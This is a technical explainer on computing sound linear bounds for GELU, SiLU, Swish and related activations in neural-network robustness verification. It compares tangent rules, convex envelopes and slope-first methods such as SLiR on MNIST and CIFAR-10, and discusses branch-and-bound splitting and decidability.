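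Let D(x) be GELU minus the chord, which is zero at l and u. If l < −√2, GELU's slope is negative to the left of −√2 and the chord's is positive, so D decreases from zero there. If u > √2, GELU's slope is above 1 to the right of √2 and the chord's is below 1, so D increases there and reaches zero only at u. D is therefore at most zero in both outer parts. Between −√2 and √2, GELU is convex, so D is also convex and never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends of this middle part, both of which are at most zero. Hence GELU lies on or below the chord throughout [l, u].

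The chord is not always an upper bound on an interval where GELU falls and then rises. On [−3, −0.5], for example, the chord is −0.064 at x = −2, below GELU's value of −0.046. The interval must also contain zero for the chord's slope to stay between 0 and 1.

The chord is also the best possible upper line on such an interval, so the verifier doesn't need to tune the upper bound. Any sound upper line must be at or above the graph at both endpoints, so it can't be below the chord anywhere between them.

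The lower side has many candidates and no single best one. One of them is always available, because

f(x) − x/2 = x(Φ(x) − ½),

and the two factors on the right never have opposite signs. The line x/2, which is the tangent at zero, is therefore below GELU everywhere.

The tangents at −0.752 and 0.752 are also sound on the whole real line. The first is horizontal and touches GELU at its minimum. The second is its mirror image, x − 0.170. The tangent at every point between −0.752 and 0.752 is sound as well, because moving the contact point from one end of this range towards the other can't push the tangent above the graph at l or u.

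On a particular interval the range of contact points usually extends further. Its left end a is the point whose tangent passes through the left endpoint of the graph, and its right end b is the point whose tangent passes through the right endpoint:

f(a) + f′(a)(l − a) = f(l)

f(b) + f′(b)(u − b) = f(u).

Neither equation has a closed-form solution, so the verifier finds a and b by binary search. If l is to the left of −√2, then a lies between −√2 and −0.752. At l, the tangent drawn at −√2 is above GELU, because GELU is concave to the left of −√2, while the tangent drawn at −0.752 is below it. As the tangent point t moves right between these two points, the tangent's value at l falls steadily. The search tests the midpoint of the bracket, keeps the half that contains a, and repeats. The bracket starts 0.66 wide, so 20 steps reduce it to less than a millionth.

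The search for b works the same way between 0.752 and √2. If l ≥ −√2, there is no concave part on the left, so a = l. Likewise, b = u if u ≤ √2.

An implementation has to keep the search inside the convex part, because t = l always solves the first equation. This is because a tangent passes through its own contact point. When the search stops, the verifier should store the end of the bracket that passed the test, since the other end gives a line that is slightly too high.

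The tangent to GELU at any contact point t in [a, b] is a sound lower bound on [l, u]. It lies at or below GELU on the convex part, including at the inflection points. It also lies at or below GELU at l because t ≥ a, and at u because t ≤ b. On each concave part, GELU minus the tangent is therefore a concave function that is nonnegative at both ends, so it is nonnegative throughout.

### The interval [−2, 1] in full

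GELU's values at the endpoints are −0.0455 and 0.8413. The chord's slope is 0.8868/3 = 0.2956, which gives the upper line

0.2956x + 0.5457.

At the right end, u = 1 is less than √2, so b = 1. At the left end, −2 is less than −√2, so the verifier has to search for a between −1.414 and −0.752. The tangent at the midpoint, −1.083, equals −0.058 at x = −2. This is below GELU's value of −0.0455, so the tangent is sound and the search moves left. The next midpoint, −1.249, gives −0.040, which is too high. The one after it, −1.166, gives −0.047 and is sound. The search converges to a ≈ −1.181.

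The lower line can therefore touch GELU anywhere from −1.181 to 1. Five of the choices look like this:

| Contact point | Lower line | Value at −2 | Value at 1 | Average gap to the chord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.18 | −0.116x − 0.277 | −0.046 | −0.393 | 0.617 |
| −0.752 | −0.170 | −0.170 | −0.170 | 0.568 |
| −0.5 | 0.133x − 0.088 | −0.353 | 0.044 | 0.552 |
| 0 | 0.5x | −1 | 0.5 | 0.648 |
| 1 | 1.083x − 0.242 | −2.409 | 0.841 | 1.182 |

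The tangent at the interval's midpoint, −0.5, has the smallest average gap. A straight line's average over an interval equals its value at the midpoint, and a sound lower line cannot exceed GELU there. The midpoint tangent equals GELU at that point, so it encloses the least area whenever the midpoint is a permitted contact point.

The best contact point depends on what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output, so the line with the least area doesn't always give the tightest bound on the network's output. If the network's output is f(z), the horizontal line gives the exact lower bound, −0.170, while the midpoint tangent gives −0.353. If the output is f(z) − 0.5z, the tangent at zero gives the exact lower bound, 0, while the midpoint tangent gives −0.456.

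The same effect shows up in sigmoid networks. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a small network for which lines of minimal area lead to a lower bound of −0.079 on the output margin, so the proof fails. Looser lines, tangent at the endpoints of the interval, give 0.177 and prove the property. The paper also compares existing tools on 20 networks. VeriNet, which minimises the area, certified the largest perturbations on 13 of them, and DeepCert, which chooses some of its tangents differently, on the other seven. The two tools' results differed by less than 3%.

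α,β-CROWN therefore treats each contact point as a parameter. It computes the bound on the output, works out how the bound would change if each contact point moved a little, shifts the points in the direction that improves the bound, and repeats. A point that would leave the range from a to b stops at the edge. Every setting along the way is sound, so the verifier can stop at any time and keep the best bound so far.

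Tuning also makes the starting point matter less. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* describes a finer case distinction for GELU, with one contact point for the lower line and separate ones for upper lines that touch the left and right concave parts. Each contact point starts at the middle of the interval, or at the nearest sound point if the middle is unsound. These bounds were significantly tighter than those of Shi and colleagues before tuning, but the difference was minimal after tuning. The method in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* instead fixes a slope first and then computes how far to shift the line.

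### SiLU and Swish

The proofs for intervals that contain zero also hold for SiLU, because it has all the properties of GELU that they use. SiLU's gate σ(x) lies between 0 and 1, so the chord's slope does too. SiLU is convex between its inflection points at about ±2.40 and concave outside them. Its slope is negative in the left concave part and above 1 in the right one. The chord is therefore a sound upper line on every interval that contains zero. The line x/2 is again a sound lower line, because σ(x) − ½ has the same sign as x.

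SiLU is convex on [−2, 1], so every tangent there is a sound lower line and the verifier needs no search. The interval [−4, 2] contains the left inflection point. The chord over this interval is 0.306x + 1.150, and the lower lines touch the curve at points from about −1.879 to 2. Using GELU's inflection points for SiLU would put the convex part in the wrong place, and so would using SiLU's for a Swish unit with β = 2, whose inflection points are at about ±1.20.

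The verifier can reuse the SiLU code for Swish with positive β, because xσ(βx) = SiLU(βx)/β. It computes lines for SiLU over [βl, βu], keeps their slopes and divides their intercepts by β. If px + q is below SiLU on the scaled interval, then px + q/β is below Swish on the original one.

Lines that bound exact GELU may not bound its tanh approximation, because a tangent has no margin at its contact point and a chord has none at its endpoints. Shifting the lower line down and the upper line up by 0.001 makes the pair sound for both formulas.

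### Envelopes: the tightest convex and concave bounds

Convex and concave envelopes can bound a single neuron more tightly than straight lines. The convex envelope of a function on [l, u] is the highest convex function that stays on or below it, and the concave envelope is the lowest concave function that stays on or above it. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the region between the two is the best convex relaxation of a single neuron. In the same proof, the convex envelope's value at each point is the highest value that any sound lower line reaches there.

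The tangents from a to b therefore trace out GELU's convex envelope. Wilhelm, Wang and Stuber (2022), in *Convex and Concave Envelopes of Artificial Neural Network Activation Functions*, derive it for intervals that contain both inflection points. It has three pieces:

1. From l to a, it is the straight line from the left endpoint of the graph to the point where that line touches the function.
2. From a to b, it is the function itself.
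3. From b to u, it is the straight line from the second touching point to the right endpoint.

Wilhelm and colleagues call a and b tie points and give the same equations for them that Shi and colleagues solve by binary search. The concave envelope is the chord. In their proof of this, they mention only that the function falls and then rises, which isn't sufficient, as [−3, −0.5] shows. The theorem still holds, because an interval with both inflection points contains zero and the argument about the chord's slope applies.

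If the interval contains only the right inflection point, the known envelopes for S-shaped functions apply directly. If it contains only the left one, the same formulas apply to −f, which is convex and then concave, like a sigmoid. Negating the resulting bounds and swapping upper with lower gives the bounds on f.

On [−2, 1], the convex envelope is a straight line up to −1.181 and GELU from there on. The area between the envelope and the chord is about 1.06. The best pair of straight lines, the chord and the midpoint tangent, encloses an area of 1.66, which is more than 50% larger. Linear bound propagation can't easily use the tighter envelope because it bounds each activation with one line above and one below. Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out that with several lines per neuron, the number of constraints grows exponentially from layer to layer.

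An envelope is the best bound on a neuron only when the neuron is treated as a function of its pre-activation z. *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (2024) distinguishes this from the best convex relaxation of the neuron as a function of all its inputs, which can be tighter. For ReLU, the exact multi-input relaxation can need exponentially many linear constraints.

Envelopes are most useful in global optimisation, where a solver must find a model's best input and prove that no other input is better by more than a small tolerance. Engineers use global optimisation when a trained network replaces a slow simulation, for example of a chemical process. The solver repeatedly splits the input region and computes a convex lower bound on each part. General-purpose solvers often build these bounds with McCormick's rules from the 1970s, which combine bounds on simple expressions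 into bounds on sums, products and compositions. For GELU or SiLU, these rules bound x and the gate separately, which loosens the result, as in LeanCert's interval product. The envelope avoids this loss because it treats the activation as one function.

The envelope takes longer to compute than the McCormick version because it requires searching for the tie points. On [−3, 3], Wilhelm and colleagues measured 1.41 microseconds for SiLU's envelope and 0.19 for the McCormick version. For GELU, the times were 249 and 135 microseconds.

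They then tested whether tighter bounds make up for the extra time. Their benchmark has 100 small random-weight networks per activation function, each with two to five inputs, one to four hidden layers and two to five neurons per layer. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem to minimise the sum of a network's outputs over a box. They compared their own solver, EAGO, with and without envelopes, against the open-source solver SCIP and the commercial solver BARON, neither of which supports GELU.

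| | EAGO with envelopes | EAGO with McCormick's rules | SCIP | BARON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU problems solved, of 100 | 91 | 78 | 64 | 87 |
| GELU problems solved, of 100 | 76 | 59 | – | – |
| Typical time for SiLU, seconds | 5.0 | 36.8 | 43.1 | 9.6 |
| Typical time for GELU, seconds | 19.6 | 82.7 | – | – |

The times are averaged using a shifted geometric mean, which keeps a few very slow problems from dominating. Envelopes made EAGO about seven times as fast on SiLU and four times as fast on GELU, even though each bound took longer to compute. They also made it about four times as fast on sigmoid, but the number of solved problems rose only from 94 to 96.

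Envelopes also helped on the problems that EAGO didn't finish. A solver that runs out of time still has the best solution it found and a proven lower bound, and the relative gap between them limits how far that solution can be from the optimum. With envelopes, the average gap fell from 9.9 to 0.17 for SiLU and from 33 to 0.95 for GELU.

These networks are tiny by verification standards. They have at most 20 hidden neurons, and the solver still failed in about a quarter of cases with GELU networks of that size. Wilhelm and colleagues used random weights because they knew of no public benchmark of trained networks for global optimisation. They expect trained networks to behave similarly, based on earlier work with tanh.

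In the experiments, all the solvers reported that a few sigmoid and softplus problems had no feasible input, although every point of the box was feasible (softplus is another smooth function similar to ReLU). Wilhelm and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors in the linear bounds that the solvers derive from the envelopes or from McCormick's rules. SCIP also returned one such result for SiLU, and the cause is not specific to any activation function. A rigorous verifier therefore needs directed rounding for slopes and intercepts too, so that each bounding line stays on the correct side of the graph.

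## Straight-line bounds computed from a chosen slope

The tangent rules for GELU need a separate proof for each kind of interval, and a new activation function needs new proofs. A verifier without such rules can break the function into simpler operations, which loses a lot of precision, or automatically compute bounding lines for the whole function.

### Bounding the two factors separately

GELU is x times Φ(x), so a verifier can bound the two factors and then bound their product. For x in [−1, 1], Φ(x) lies in [0.159, 0.841]. Multiplying the two intervals gives [−0.841, 0.841], while GELU's true range is [−0.170, 0.841]. The lower bound of −0.841 would require x = −1 and Φ(x) = 0.841 at the same time, but Φ(x) only reaches 0.841 at x = 1. LeanCert's interval product loses precision in the same way, and Wilhelm and colleagues call the cause the "dependency problem".

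Using lines instead of intervals preserves part of the link between the factors. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, give an example for Swish with β = 1 on [−1.5, 5.5]. AutoLiRPA, a library for linear bound propagation, first encloses the gate:

0.11x + 0.35 ≤ σ(x) ≤ 0.22x + 0.51.

It then bounds the product. Write g for the value of the gate. On this interval x is at least −1.5 and g is at least about 0.18, so (x + 1.5)(g − 0.18) is never negative. Multiplying out gives

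xg ≥ −1.5g + 0.18x + 0.27.

Because g has a negative coefficient, its upper line replaces it:

xg ≥ −0.15x − 0.495.

This lower line slopes downwards, although Swish rises over most of the interval. At x = 5.5, the line is at −1.32 and Swish is at 5.48. The upper line, 0.825x + 0.96, is almost exactly the chord, so nearly all the looseness comes from the lower line. A lower line fitted to Swish as a whole, such as 1.06x − 0.37, reaches 5.46 at x = 5.5. With the same upper line, it reduces the average gap between the two bounds from 3.41 to 0.86.

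Paulsen and Wang tested image classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When AutoLiRPA decomposed the activation function into its component operations, they verified 1% of the test images for GELU and 34% for Swish. When they fitted lines to the whole function instead, they verified 72% and 76%. Decomposition probably worked less well for GELU because they define it by the tanh formula, which contains more operations than Swish and so more places to lose precision.

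Their experiments also include a case where decomposition does no harm. An LSTM, an older type of network for text, multiplies the sigmoid of one number by the tanh of another, so the factors have no shared input for decomposition to ignore. On an LSTM that classifies film reviews, decomposition verified 93% of the inputs and whole-function lines verified 91%.

### From a slope to a sound line

SLiR, the method that Kern and colleagues introduced in June 2026, computes lines for the whole function. It chooses the slope first and then shifts the line until it is sound. For a slope m on [l, u], the lowest sound upper line is mx + b, where

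b = max of f(x) − mx over [l, u].

The highest sound lower line with that slope uses the minimum instead. Any slope gives a sound line this way. Tangents at some contact points give false bounds, so using tangents first requires a proof of which points are safe.

Take GELU on [−2, 1] with m = 0.25. As in the four-point check, only the endpoints and the points where GELU's own slope is 0.25 matter. The slope condition is

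Φ(x) + xφ(x) = 0.25,

and a numerical search finds its only solution, x ≈ −0.324. That leaves three values to compare:

| x | GELU(x) − 0.25x |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.4545 |
| −0.324 | −0.0398 |
| 1 | 0.5913 |

After rounding outwards, the bounds are

0.25x − 0.0399 ≤ GELU(x) ≤ 0.25x + 0.5914.

Apart from the rounding, the lower line is the tangent at −0.324, and the upper one passes through the right endpoint of the graph.

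The difficult step is solving the slope equation. For sigmoid, the slope is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)), so the equation is quadratic in σ(x) and the solution has a formula. For GELU and Swish, x appears both inside the gate and as a factor outside it, and the solution has no convenient closed form.

HardSwish, a cheap approximation of Swish, avoids the problem. It is zero up to −3, equal to x from 3 onwards, and x(x + 3)/6 in between. Like Swish, it has a dip, with a minimum of −0.375 at −1.5. On the middle piece its slope is (2x + 3)/6, so the slope equals m at

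x = 3m − 3/2.

For m = 0.25, HardSwish minus 0.25x has its minimum on [−2, 1] at x = −0.75, where it equals −0.09375. The lower line is therefore 0.25x − 0.09375. HardSwish is convex between −3 and 3, so the maximum difference is at an endpoint. It is 5/12, at x = 1, which makes the upper line 0.25x + 5/12. On intervals that extend past this range, the verifier also checks the corners at ±3.

### Replacing the curve with straight segments

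For GELU and Swish, SLiR encloses the function once between two piecewise linear functions and uses them to compute the offset of every straight-line bound. To build them, it draws chords between neighbouring points on the graph, then shifts each chord down until it is a sound lower bound on its own interval. It shifts a copy of each chord up in the same way to get an upper bound.

A coarse version for GELU on [−2, 1] needs only three segments:

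| Stretch | Lower segment |
|---|---|
| [−2, −1] | −0.113x − 0.274 |
| [−1, 0] | 0.159x − 0.076 |
| [0, 1] | 0.841x − 0.076 |

To find the lower offset for m = 0.25, the verifier subtracts 0.25x from each segment. Each result is a straight segment, so its lowest value is at one end. The sign of its slope determines which end. The three lowest values are 0.089, −0.076 and −0.076, so the line 0.25x − 0.076 is sound, though looser than the exact one, whose offset is about −0.040.

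SLiR uses much shorter segments, each as long as possible while its chord stays within about 0.0001 of the function. Near zero, where GELU curves most, the segments are about 0.03 long. Neighbouring segments may not meet after the shifts, but the bounds are still sound because each segment only has to bound the function on its own interval.

The shift of each segment must be a proven bound. SLiR computes it with Piyavskii's method from 1972, which needs only a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steep the function can be. Suppose we want a lower bound for GELU on [−2, 0], with the constant 1.129. GELU is −0.0455 at the left end and 0 at the right. If it fell inward from both ends as steeply as the constant allows, the two lines would meet at about x = −1.02, at a height of −1.15, so GELU can't be lower than that.

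The method then evaluates GELU at the meeting point, which gives −0.157, and repeats the argument on both halves, raising the lower bound to −0.65. Each further step samples the lowest remaining point, and the bound approaches the true minimum of −0.170. The method can stop at any step with a sound result. SLiR starts with 100 evenly spaced samples and allows up to 1,000 steps.

Kern and colleagues made two improvements. The first is to use a separate Lipschitz constant for each part of the domain. On [−2, 0], GELU is never steeper than 0.5, so the first bound is already −0.52 instead of −1.15.

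The second improvement uses the sign of the subtracted line's slope. The standard method adds the steepness of the line to that of f, so for GELU minus x it uses 1.129 + 1 = 2.129 in both directions. But subtracting x lowers every slope by 1, so the slopes of the difference lie between −2.129 and 0.129. Going left from a sampled point, the difference can fall by at most 0.129 per unit instead of 2.129.

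SLiR builds one envelope per layer, wide enough to cover the input ranges of all its neurons, and reuses it throughout slope tuning. The work of proving bounds therefore depends on the width of the envelope, not the number of neurons. Earlier tools for general activation functions needed a new proof for every line, which would be far too slow if the slopes changed at each tuning step.

Sigmoid and tanh have exact formulas, so the envelope can be compared against them. On a sigmoid network with six layers of 500 neurons, SLiR verified 33 of 100 MNIST images with the formula and 31 with the envelope. On a tanh network of the same size, it verified 21 with either method, but took 11,364 seconds with the envelope and 4,953 with the formula.

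### Which slopes to try

Every slope gives a sound line, but many of the lines are never useful. On [−2, 1], the upper line with slope 0.25 meets the chord at x = 1 and is above it everywhere else. At x = −2, the line is at 0.091 and the chord is at −0.046. The line with slope 0.25 is therefore never a better choice than the chord, whatever the coefficients in the rest of the network.

Kern and colleagues prove that the useful slopes are those of the graph's convex and concave envelopes, which are the lower and upper edges of its convex hull. For GELU on [−2, 1], the only useful slope for upper lines is the chord's, 0.296, while the useful slopes for lower lines range from −0.116 to 1.083.

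SLiR estimates the hull from sampled points. The estimate doesn't have to be proved correct, because a small error in the slope range can make a line looser but never unsound.

Within the range, SLiR first looks for slopes that enclose a small area between the two lines, using 100 steps of gradient descent. It then tunes the slopes of all neurons together to tighten the bound on the network's output. A plain gradient step can easily overshoot, because the useful ranges vary so much in width. In one example, for an S-shaped function called LogLog, the range runs only from 0.057 to 0.125. SLiR therefore tunes a parameter θ that can take any value and sets

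slope = a_min + (a_max − a_min)·σ(θ),

where a_min and a_max are the ends of the range. The slope then always stays inside, and the size of a step adapts to the width of the range.

For GELU, this procedure gives almost the same lines as the tangent rules of Shi and colleagues. A lower line with a useful slope is a tangent at one of the permitted contact points, or the chord where no tangent is sound. SLiR's lines are slightly looser because of the envelope. Its main advantage is that users can add a function with little work, by providing a Lipschitz constant or a formula for the points with slope m. α-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that tunes bounding lines without splitting the problem, needs 1,340 lines of code for the functions that both tools support, while SLiR needs 154.

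### Three tools with fixed lines

Three earlier tools also fit lines to the whole function, but they produce one fixed pair for each interval. LinSyn samples the function and uses linear programming to find the line that is sound at the samples and leaves the least area between itself and the function. It then uses the solver dReal to prove that the line is sound over the whole interval, shifting the line if necessary.

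Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *Example Guided Synthesis of Linear Approximations for Neural Network Verification*, do this work in advance. Their tool divides the intervals within [−10, 10] into groups and assigns each group either the chord or a tangent, using a small learned model to predict the tangent's contact point. It then shifts the line by the largest error anywhere in the group. This preparation took about 13 hours of processor time for GELU, but looking up a line afterwards is fast.

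*SOL* (Biktairov and Deshmukh, 2023) samples more densely where the line touches the function and uses Lipschitz constants to get within a chosen tolerance of the least possible area.

### The comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Kern and colleagues compared these tools with SLiR and α-CROWN on convolutional image classifiers that Paulsen and Wang had trained. The MNIST networks have 2,608 hidden neurons in three layers, and the CIFAR-10 networks have 5,376 in four. Each test used 100 images, excluding any the network already misclassified. Pixels could change by up to 8/255 on MNIST and 1/255 on CIFAR-10.

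Besides GELU and Swish, the comparison includes Mish, x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)), another smooth function with a dip below zero. The first row of the table gives the number of images for which an attack found no counterexample, and no sound verifier can verify more images than that. Arrows show the results before and after 20 steps of tuning.

| Images verified, of 100 | GELU, MNIST | Swish, MNIST | Mish, MNIST | GELU, CIFAR-10 | Swish, CIFAR-10 | Mish, CIFAR-10 |
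|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling from attacks | 92 | 86 | 92 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| α-CROWN | 64 → 70 | 34 → 47 | 0 → 6 | 11 → 14 | 2 → 5 | 0 → 1 |
| SLiR | 72 → 75 | 76 → 76 | 63 → 66 | 20 → 21 | 23 → 23 | 19 → 20 |
| LinSyn | 72 | 76 | – | 20 | 23 | – |
| Example-guided | 70 | 74 | 28 | 19 | 23 | 19 |
| SOL | 73 | 76 | – | 20 | 24 | – |

The counts for SOL come from its own paper. The CIFAR-10 percentages in the older papers look higher because they exclude misclassified images. For example, LinSyn's 31% for GELU matches the 20 images here if the network classified about 65 of the 100 correctly. Kern and colleagues define GELU as xΦ(x) instead of using the tanh formula, which creates a small mismatch in the GELU columns but is unlikely to explain gaps of several images.

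SLiR's largest lead over α-CROWN is on Swish and Mish, which α-CROWN decomposes. Before tuning, α-CROWN's count for Swish on MNIST is 34, which matches the 34% that Paulsen and Wang measured for AutoLiRPA's decomposition. Tuning raises the count but still leaves α-CROWN 29 images behind SLiR. The tangent rules for GELU also work for Swish with different inflection points, and α-CROWN's count would probably rise sharply if it used them. The gap therefore doesn't show that tangents are worse than shifted lines.

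Decomposition works even worse for Mish because its formula has more parts. It also gives the verifier more layers to process, which lengthens the running time. On the CIFAR-10 network with Mish, α-CROWN ran for over 21 hours and verified one image.

GELU allows a fairer comparison of the two approaches because α-CROWN has hand-derived lines for it. With these lines, α-CROWN verifies far more images than with decomposition, which verified 1% on the same task. SLiR still verifies eight more images than α-CROWN before tuning and five more afterwards. Since both choose from nearly the same lines, most of the difference must come from where the tuning starts and how far it gets in 20 steps.

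Kern and colleagues show GELU intervals on which α-CROWN's initial lines enclose more area than SLiR's. When an interval contains zero, α-CROWN's upper line is the chord, the best possible choice, so the extra area must come from the point where its lower line touches the curve. On [−2, 1], a poor contact point can more than double the average gap between the lines. In Kern and colleagues' tanh example, α-CROWN's lines enclose an area of 7.48, compared with 4.54 for SLiR's.

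The example-guided tool has a different weakness, which shows on Mish. It uses one learned rule and one shift for all intervals that start between −9 and −8 and end between −1 and 0. The shift has to cover the worst case in the group, so it loosens the upper line even on intervals where the prediction was good. On MNIST the tool verified 28 Mish images, compared with 63 for SLiR before tuning.

### What tuning costs and gains

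The total running times for all images, on four processor cores, were as follows:

| Seconds, before → after tuning | α-CROWN | SLiR |
|---|---|---|
| GELU, MNIST | 6.7 → 3,488 | 647 → 5,794 |
| Swish, MNIST | 9.8 → 3,959 | 567 → 5,860 |
| Mish, MNIST | 45 → 16,172 | 857 → 6,213 |
| GELU, CIFAR-10 | 13.6 → 19,465 | 466 → 17,880 |
| Swish, CIFAR-10 | 14.5 → 16,339 | 434 → 18,372 |
| Mish, CIFAR-10 | 451 → 76,707 | 462 → 18,806 |

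SLiR starts slowly because it has to build the envelopes and search for good initial slopes. After tuning, the two tools take similar times on CIFAR-10 for GELU and Swish.

Tuning SLiR's lines gained little on these networks. On MNIST, it verified three more GELU images and no more Swish images, and took about nine or ten times as long. On Swish networks, SOL's fixed lines verify as many MNIST images as SLiR's tuned lines, and one more CIFAR-10 image. Kern and colleagues report verifying up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods, but that figure matches the result for a different function, LiSHT (x·tanh(x)), where SLiR verified 86 MNIST images and the example-guided tool verified 11. For GELU, the best earlier method verified 73 images, two fewer than SLiR.

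Kern and colleagues also removed one part of SLiR at a time, with similar results. On the MNIST network with GELU, every reduced version verified 74 images after tuning, compared with 75 for the full version. For Swish, the counts were 76 or 77. The hull restriction increased the GELU running time by about 50%, from 3,389 to 5,095 seconds, and led to one more verified image.

The same parts matter much more for other functions. For LogLog, the number of verified images fell from 32 to 25 without the hull restriction, and to 24 when SLiR tuned the slopes directly instead of through θ. Kern and colleagues also found that both changes to Piyavskii's method narrowed the output bounds, even where the number of verified images barely changed.

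### The gap to the ceiling

On MNIST, SLiR left 17 images undecided with GELU and 10 with Swish, meaning that it couldn't verify them and the attack couldn't break them. The attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely. It can miss counterexamples, so a stronger attack might lower the ceilings of 92 and 86. These results don't show how many of the undecided images are robust.

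It also doesn't measure how hard GELU is compared with Swish, because the two networks have different weights. A ReLU network can have such a gap too.

Better lines for single neurons are unlikely to close much of the remaining gap. Replacing decomposition with whole-function lines made the final output bounds two to five times narrower, but when Biktairov and Deshmukh tightened SOL's tolerance from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷, the bounds narrowed by only a fraction of 1%. Tuning can still find lines that suit the network better, though even the best two straight lines can't closely follow a curve over a wide interval.

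The gap is wider on CIFAR-10, where SLiR verified 21 of at most 60 GELU images. Biktairov and Deshmukh also tried perturbations of 2/255 and 4/255 on the CIFAR-10 networks, but every method verified too few images for a useful comparison. None of the tools in these experiments split a neuron's interval. Splitting would let each line cover a shorter piece of the curve.

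## Where to split a neuron's interval

To split a neuron, the verifier picks a branching point p inside its pre-activation interval [l, u] and creates two cases, one with the pre-activation in [l, p] and the other with it in [p, u]. It then computes tighter linear bounds for that neuron in each case and has to prove the property in both.

A ReLU neuron needs only one split, at zero, because both halves are then exactly linear. GELU and SiLU stay curved, so any split leaves some gap between the function and its linear bounds in both halves, and the verifier may have to split the same neuron again. For these functions, zero is only one of many possible split points.

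One split can be enough to prove a property. In a small example, two GELU neurons receive the same number z from [−1, 1], and the output h is the first neuron's value minus the second's, plus 0.1. h is always 0.1, but linear bound propagation can't prove h > 0 without a split. It uses the lower line (the tangent at zero) for the first neuron and the upper line (the chord) for the second. These lines are 0.341 apart, so the lower bound on h is −0.241. After a split at zero, the best lines in each half are only 0.075 apart, which raises the lower bound to 0.025 and proves h > 0.

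Better lines are not the only benefit, because each case also excludes some of the network's inputs. In the case z ≤ p, the quantity z − p is never positive, so for any μ ≥ 0

h ≥ h + μ(z − p).

A lower bound on the right-hand side is therefore a lower bound on h in that case, even if the verifier computes it over the whole input box. GenBaB, the branch-and-bound method that Shi and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN, uses multipliers like μ to encode its splits. When it splits a neuron, it leaves the pre-activation intervals of all other neurons unchanged to save time.

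### How fast the error shrinks

Take an interval of width w = u − l on which the activation f is convex, and let M be the largest value of f″ there. The upper line is the chord. Let D(x) be the chord minus f(x), which is zero at both ends and has second derivative −f″(x), so never below −M. Compare it with the parabola

P(x) = (M/2)(x − l)(u − x),

which is also zero at both ends and has second derivative exactly −M. The difference P − D has second derivative f″ − M, which is at most zero. It is therefore concave, and since it is zero at both ends it can't be negative in between. So D is never above P, and P is largest at the midpoint, where it equals

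(M/2)(w/2)² = Mw²/8.

The lower line parallel to the chord touches f where D is largest, so the two lines are at most Mw²/8 apart.

The second derivatives of GELU, SiLU and Swish are all largest at zero, where they equal 2φ(0) ≈ 0.80, 0.50 and β/2 respectively. For GELU, M/8 is about 0.1, so the gap is at most about 0.1w². This bound is 0.40 on [−1, 1], where the true gap is 0.341, and 0.10 on [0, 1], where the true gap is 0.075.

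The same argument applies to intervals that contain an inflection point. GELU's second derivative never falls below −0.108, which it reaches at ±2, so GELU rises above the chord by at most 0.108w²/8. Shifting the chord up by that amount and down by 0.80w²/8 gives two sound bounding lines about 0.11w² apart. Halving an interval therefore divides the guaranteed gap by four, wherever the interval lies.

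Interval arithmetic improves more slowly, since the range of f over a short interval shrinks only in proportion to w. The difference becomes large when the margin is small. In the example above, replace the added constant 0.1 by a margin δ and keep halving the pieces of [−1, 1] until every one of them is proved:

| Margin δ | Pieces with chord and tangent | Pieces with interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
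| 0.01 | 8 | more than 100 |
| 0.0001 | 64 | more than 10,000 |

A margin 100 times smaller needs about ten times as many pieces with lines (eight times here, because repeated halving gives only powers of two) and about 100 times as many with intervals.

In this example h is equally close to zero everywhere, so the verifier has to cut the whole interval finely. Usually h comes close to its minimum only near a few points, and a solver can concentrate its splits there. Having to make too many splits near these points is called the cluster effect in global optimisation. According to *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017), overcoming it requires bounds whose error shrinks at least with the square of the interval's width. According to *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020), finding the optimum to within a tolerance ε takes time polynomial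 in 1/ε if the error shrinks in proportion to the width, but generally a constant times log(1/ε) if it shrinks with the square of the width. The constant can be very large for badly conditioned problems.

### When splitting settles the question

Suppose the verifier splits every neuron's interval into pieces of width at most w. Each neuron then adds an error of at most about 0.11w², which the later weights can enlarge, so the error in the bound on h is at most Cw² for some constant C that depends on the network. There are three possibilities:

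1. If the minimum of h over the input box is positive, Cw² eventually drops below it and the verifier proves the property.
2. If the minimum is negative, h is also negative in some small region around the worst input. A search that samples each remaining case will eventually find a counterexample.
3. If the minimum is exactly zero, the property h > 0 is false, but only at inputs where h is exactly zero. The lower bounds approach zero without ever passing it, and no computation with rounded numbers can confirm that h is zero at a point. The splitting may go on forever.

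Branch and bound for GELU is therefore complete except when the margin is zero. Weakening the property to h ≥ 0 makes it true in the third case, but doesn't generally make it provable. With δ = 0 in the example above, the lower bound on h is minus the gap, which is negative for every piece, however short. (A lucky choice of lines can still succeed on other problems, as the tangent at zero does for f(z) − 0.5z ≥ 0.)

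Nobody knows whether another algorithm could settle every case for smooth activations. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that, for networks built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, this question is equivalent to one the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison, and he asked whether one exists for statements that can also use the exponential function. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) still lists the answer as unknown.

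A positive answer to Tarski's question would also cover SiLU networks, though SiLU isn't named in the theorem, because y = xσ(x) is equivalent to y(1 + e⁻ˣ) = x. Exact GELU contains erf, an integral that isn't included in the language of real arithmetic with the exponential function.

Allowing a tolerance removes the difficulty. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study a version of the problem in which the verifier must report a violation if some output comes within δ of the forbidden region, and must report safety if every output stays more than 2δ away. Between those limits, either answer is acceptable. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for GELU, Swish and most other common activations, even when no hidden layer has more than six neurons. Exact verification of ReLU networks is also NP-complete.

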